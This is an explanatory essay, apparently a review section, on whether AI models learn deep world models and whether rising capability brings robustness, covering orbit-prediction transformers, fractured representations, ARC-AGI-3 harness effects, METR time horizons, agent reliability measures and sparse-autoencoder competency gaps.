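Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict the paths of planets had learned anything like Isaac Newton's law of force. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry without knowing Newton's law, which also explains other kinds of motion.

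The test examines a model's inductive bias, meaning the rules it tends to infer from a small amount of data. Researchers train the model briefly on many small artificial data sets that fit the proposed world model, then look at its predictions for other inputs. The model should make the same prediction for inputs that represent the same state of the world, and usually different predictions for inputs that represent different states. As with reworded questions, testers need both checks, because a model that always gave the same answer would pass the first.

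When Vafa and colleagues trained the orbit model on a small set of gravitational forces, it predicted other forces badly. They then searched for a formula to fit its predictions. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the data they used.

The network may have had little reason to learn about forces, since it could predict orbits accurately without them. The size of the force also depends on the planet's mass, and a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. That could explain some errors in the size of the force, but it less easily explains a formula that looks nothing like Newton's. The experiment does show that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned the deeper law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on inductive biases in transformers, calls the reason for the failure unclear.

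In Othello, models tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. One would expect this from training that rewards only predicting the next move.

### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such inconsistencies may arise because ordinary training tends to produce what it calls fracture and entanglement. Fracture splits one concept into several separate mechanisms, so a network might count bricks in one way and apples in another. Entanglement mixes up mechanisms that should be independent, so the kind of object might interfere with the counting.

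Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They then trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull.

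The two pictures of a skull look identical, but the networks produce them differently. The Picbreeder network uses mostly the same mechanism for both halves of the face, and changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or close an eye. The other network draws each half with a disorganised patchwork of mechanisms, and changing a weight distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like a face.

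Networks that draw a single picture are only loosely comparable to language models, and there is little direct evidence about larger models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

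GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it. The identical skulls show that this is possible. If so, better answers alone can't refute the hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two networks can agree on every ordinary output but respond differently when someone intervenes.

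The hypothesis therefore needs tests inside the network. If it is wrong about addition, an intervention that changes how a model adds pencils should change how it adds chickens in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues changed models' representations of belief, the effects carried over between tasks. Similar results for many concepts would count against the claim that models understand only in fragments. So would a model that handled detours, definitions and examples equally well.

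### Real competence of a non-human kind

The third position builds on Millière and Rathkopf's point that a model can be competent without working as people do. If a network uses real information in its input to succeed on new cases, it has some competence, even if people can't perceive that information.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found are real properties of the objects or artefacts, by-products of how people or machines record and process data. He argues that even an artefact may carry useful information.

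Lens flare is a familiar example of an artefact that carries information. The bright spots in a photograph show where the sun was, although they are not objects in the scene. Someone who understands how a lens produces them can use them safely, and knows that they will disappear with a different lens. A network may use an artefact equally well until the camera changes. The metal token in the pneumonia scans was another informative artefact. Buckner therefore recommends studying where these patterns come from before dismissing or trusting them.

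Human competence has strange gaps as well. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. Human reasoning also depends on content. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers. In a 1982 experiment by Griggs and Cox, about three quarters succeeded when the rule was that beer drinkers must be over a certain age, although the logic was the same. Few would conclude from the card task that people don't understand "if", and GPT-3's trouble with chickens is a failure of the same general kind.

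*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar argument to chains of thought. It argues that a model that imitates human reasoning step by step is really reasoning, because the process can produce new information. It also calls it odd to demand that models flawlessly solve problems that most people can't.

Comparing model failures to human illusions has limits, because people can learn that an illusion misleads them and use a ruler, and psychologists can predict which illusions will affect almost everyone. Mitchell objects that language models' errors are harder to predict. Uneven abilities are also more dangerous when users expect a model's abilities to resemble a person's. Someone who sees a model solve a difficult problem will reasonably but wrongly assume that it can solve an easier one.

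The difference between machine and human errors can partly be measured. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people with small language models on deliberately confusing computer code. The correlation between human and model accuracy on each task ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 for the reasoning models and was close to zero for the others. Reasoning models may therefore share some human difficulties, but even at 0.47, human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the tasks rank by model accuracy.

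A higher correlation across many kinds of task would count against the claim that the competence is non-human. The claim that it is real would be undermined if the system did no better than guessing whenever the data came from a new source, because it would have learned only the peculiarities of its training set. Defenders also need to say in advance where they expect a system to succeed, or no failure could count against them.

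### What neural networks can represent and learn

One network that does something is enough to refute the claim that no neural network can do it. Lake and Baroni's 2023 transformer handled new combinations, the Othello model trained on artificial games had a largely coherent model of the board, and the Picbreeder network used one mechanism for both sides of a face. None of these results shows that a large language model does the same.

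A network that can represent a solution may also fail to find it through training. Vafa and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work proving that transformers with few layers can represent any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Manhattan's street map is such a system. Transformers can also learn these systems when their training examples include the system's current state. The Manhattan models were trained only on directions, and even the best of them had an incoherent map. Small transformers had the same difficulty learning multiplication.

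The strongest remaining objection to neural networks is therefore about how they are trained. Most of the successes depended on special tasks, unusually varied data or an unusual method of search, and developers can't easily arrange these for every subject in a general-purpose model. Kumar and colleagues expect the problem to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce. They also leave open the possibility that a network merges its separate mechanisms into one when it has seen enough examples, and that this may have happened when GPT-4 learned to count chickens.

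## Whether more capable models are more robust

Wider training may have fixed the way GPT-4 counts chickens or only hidden the weakness, and the same uncertainty applies to progress in general. Robustness may come with capability, so that strange failures disappear as average performance rises, or the gaps may remain until developers work on them directly. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their study of AI agents, leaves open whether general training methods will be enough or each aspect of reliability will need its own "painstaking work".

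### Games that people can solve

The best evidence for the first hypothesis comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that began with François Chollet's visual puzzles. The ARC Prize foundation builds the tests from tasks that people can do without special knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

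The best model scored 0.50% in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three scores come from the same standard harness, the program that connects a model to a task. The harness passes the game state to the model, carries out the model's moves and determines what the model can remember from earlier turns.

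With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
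| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is therefore not comparable with the earlier scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared it with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that Sol's score depended heavily on its memory. The two settings were retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

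The Provider Adapter doesn't tell a model anything about the games, so Astra must have been able to work out nearly all of them. Most of its failures with the standard harness seem to come from the way it kept notes. Astra still lacked robustness, since a change in the memory setup lowered its score by about 36 percentage points at maximum effort. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should succeed with the standard harness too.

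Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

The gap that looked enormous in March had mostly closed by September. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and developers knew the format, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents memorising but not that kind of practice. ARC Prize has replaced its earlier tests as models improved, each time finding new tasks that people could do but the models of the time could not. Whether it can do so again will be better evidence of robustness than another high score on ARC-AGI-3.

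### Success half the time and four times in five

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It has more than 100 software tasks, and it pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

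METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The tasks the model completes about half the time are therefore at least five times as long as those it completes about 80% of the time.

The curve can be written in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

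odds of success = (H / t)^k

H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success corresponds to odds of 4. If H is exactly 16 hours and the odds are 4 at 3.1 hours, k is about 0.84. The odds then reach 99, a 99% chance of success, only for tasks of about four minutes or less.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because the estimate would be too uncertain. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours instead of 16, the same formula would give a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its data aren't enough to determine which 50% horizon is closer to the truth. An accurate 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably.

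METR finds very similar trends for the two horizons and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. That favours the first hypothesis. If k stays at 0.84, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.8. The success rate on a three-hour task would rise from 80% to 88% after one doubling, 93% after two, and 99% after about five and a half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024. At those rates, five and a half doublings would take about two to three years. If the ratio between the horizons held, models could by then complete tasks that take people weeks of work, but still not reliably. Users who always try the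 hardest tasks within reach could therefore see little change in reliability even as each task became safer to delegate.

The original study attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes matters a great deal in long tasks. Fortune (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as warning that a 1% error rate compounds over 5,000 steps until a correct answer is a matter of chance. If the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, the chance of an error-free run would in fact be far below one in a billion billion. An agent that completes such long tasks must be correcting many of its own errors.

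The horizons are a poor guide to robustness in other respects. They average over tasks, so an 80% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each one. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success depended largely on the task, and a user could not have predicted from length alone which ones it would fail.

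METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a program can grade them. Models do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons there are very different, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. None of these horizons measures how well a model does when someone rewords a task or looks for the version it is most likely to fail.

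### Reliability compared with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measured some things the horizons don't measure. Besides outcome consistency and prompt robustness, they checked whether agents took the same actions each time, coped with faulty tools and reported lower confidence when they were likely to fail. They introduced errors, such as timeouts, into one in five tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

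| Measure | What it captures | Results in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | The same result when a task is repeated | Low in every model |
| Trajectory consistency | The same actions in the same order | Similar actions, but in varying order |
| Fault and environment robustness | Accuracy when tools fail or data formats change | Near the maximum for most models |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded instructions | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
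| Calibration | Confidence that matches the overall success rate | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better in customer service, flat or worse on general tasks |

Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become better at estimating their overall success rate on the general tasks (calibration) but no better at identifying individual failures (discrimination). For example, an agent that succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 20 tasks it failed.

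Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into a single reliability score, which rose more slowly than accuracy. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that in the preprint reliability rose half as fast as accuracy on one set of tasks and one-seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gives the slower rate for customer service and the faster one for general tasks, but probably swapped the two. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a summary by the software vendor causaLens, gives yearly gains on the general tasks of about 0.03 in reliability and 0.21 in accuracy, which is the one-seventh ratio. The preprint itself also describes moderate gains in reliability in customer service and barely any on general tasks. Both ratios are approximate, since Rabanser and colleagues later corrected a mistake in their calculation of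 outcome consistency.

Part of the difference arises because the measures are designed to exclude gains in accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 80% on the original instructions and from 36% to 72% on reworded ones. Its prompt robustness stays at 0.9, although it now fails 28% of the reworded tasks instead of 64%. Fault and environment robustness can hardly rise, because most models already score near the maximum.

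Outcome consistency can fall as a model improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it in three runs out of five, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. This may be one reason small models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

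The results for discrimination are harder to discount. As models improve, their obvious failures may disappear first, leaving subtler ones that are harder to foresee, but that doesn't help a user who relies on the agent's confidence. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the gains in calibration to the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage, which suggests that reliability improves where developers work on it. The study can't separate the effect of this later training from that of growing capability, because developers usually change both at once.

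Rabanser and colleagues also discuss how they could be wrong, since a straight-line projection of their results would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They think a straight line is the wrong model and expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. METR's curve has the same property at high success rates, where each tenfold reduction in failures takes about four doublings of the horizon if k stays at 0.84. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, Rabanser and colleagues would want an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before they stopped worrying about how an agent fails.

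### Checkable answers and published failures

Progress is probably uneven partly because developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning depends on grading a model's many attempts at a problem. A program can run tests on code or compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, so it can grade millions of attempts cheaply. Legal advice or a conversation with an upset customer is much harder to grade.

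METR's results fit this explanation, since models do better on automatically graded tasks than on messier work. The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, where a program can check whether a model has won, also fits it. But neither result isolates the cause, because messy tasks are also harder to specify and have less training data.

Checkable answers aren't enough for robustness either. A program can determine the winner of a game of Go perfectly, yet KataGo trained on millions of such results without learning to defend its rings of stones. The checker grades only the cases that come up in training, and it rewards only what it measures. For example, if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing never lowers a model's score, so this reward alone gives the model no reason to admit uncertainty.

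Another possible cause is that developers patch published failures one at a time. A well-known mistake is embarrassing, easy to reproduce and correctable with only a few hundred extra examples. Developers rarely disclose such patches, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an old failure disappeared because of one. New failures keep appearing, but this isn't conclusive evidence of patching, because people who enjoy finding failures will search for longer as models improve.

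A patch and a general repair should affect unpublished related cases differently. Suppose a model used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" and its successor counts them correctly. On a private list of words, the old model counted letters correctly in 30% and could spell 25% backwards. If the new model scores 35% and 25%, its developers have probably patched the famous word. If it scores 95% and 90%, it has gained a broader spelling ability. The tester must have written the list before the change and kept it private. For clock reading, such a list would include times that advertisements rarely show.

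The second test is to search again for failures with the same effort as before. By this standard, KataGo's training on ring attacks was closer to a patch, because a new attacker soon beat it with a ring of a different shape. GPT-5.4's extra reasoning in the ordering task was closer to a general repair, although the model still often failed on the longest reworded lists.

A repair should also leave other behaviour intact. In the SaliTrap study, for example, instructions that helped models notice impossible requests could also make them comply more often. A tester who measured only the first effect would have overestimated the improvement.

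### Equal averages and unequal losses

Even a real improvement in a benchmark average may not help a particular user. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models the difference between a system's loss on a benchmark and its loss in use. The loss in use is higher exactly when an organisation uses the system mostly for the tasks the system handles worst.

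In an invented example, a benchmark gives equal weight to three kinds of task. System A makes errors in 10% of each kind. System B is much more uneven, but its average is the same:

| Task | System A's errors | System B's errors | Share of work at a refund desk | Share of work at a research office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 10% | 2% | 10% | 70% |
| Answering policy questions | 10% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
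| Processing refunds | 10% | 24% | 70% | 10% |

The average error rate in use is the sum of each task's share multiplied by its error rate. System A makes errors in 10% of tasks at both organisations. For System B at the refund desk, the figure is:

0.10 × 2% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.70 × 24% = 17.8%

At the research office, System B's rate is only 4.6%. The refund desk should choose System A and the research office should choose System B, but neither can tell from the benchmark which system to prefer.

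Which repairs are worth making also depends on an organisation's mix of tasks. Halving System B's errors on refunds would lower its error rate by 4 percentage points on the benchmark, 8.4 points at the refund desk and only 1.2 points at the research office. Gans therefore recommends that providers publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights. An organisation can also audit its mix of tasks before it commits to a system and check outputs where errors are most likely.

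The remedy works only if the categories are fine enough. System B might process ordinary refunds perfectly but fail whenever a customer paid with two cards. The 24% figure would then be misleading for an organisation with many such customers. The example also gives every error equal weight, although a wrong refund may do far more harm than a clumsy summary.

### Looking for gaps that an average hides

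Published categories are often too broad. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which a model scored 54% overall on a mathematics test but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. The paper's method, first released in December 2025, looks for much narrower gaps without anyone having to choose the categories.

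It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's internal activations into a small number of items from a large dictionary. Each item tends to respond to one concept, such as loops in programming or the length of time in a recipe, and another language model labels the item. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, contains more than 45,000 concepts.

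For each benchmark question, the method records how strongly each concept is active, averaged over the question's tokens. The model's score on a concept is then a weighted average of its results:

concept score = sum of (result × activation) / sum of activations

Suppose the concept of a palindrome has an activation of 0.8 in one question, which the model gets wrong, and 0.1 in each of two others, which it gets right. The model's accuracy is 67%, but its score on palindromes, which weights each question by the concept's activation, is 20%. A similar calculation measures how well a benchmark covers a concept by comparing that concept's total activation with the average for all concepts.

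Across ten benchmarks, Llama scored well on concepts related to programming and to promising help. It scored badly on those related to politely refusing inappropriate requests, keeping professional boundaries, times and dates, and palindromes. Some of these weaknesses were already known, which is modest evidence that the method works. Repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the questions also changed the scores little.

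The benchmarks gave disproportionate coverage to a small number of concepts, including English football, and missed 314 others. Some of these missing concepts concerned an assistant explaining its limitations or why it needed more information. In a separate analysis, SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, had very little on compilers or computer security. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that such omissions can lead to weaknesses in the models, because developers may overlook what the benchmarks don't test or have little incentive to improve it.

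A low concept score doesn't establish a weakness by itself, because the concept may be active in the hardest questions. The researchers acknowledge this problem and haven't yet corrected for it. They tested five small open models, so the weaknesses they found may not apply to the strongest current models. The method also can't detect gaps in concepts that a model doesn't represent at all, and these could include some of the most serious gaps.
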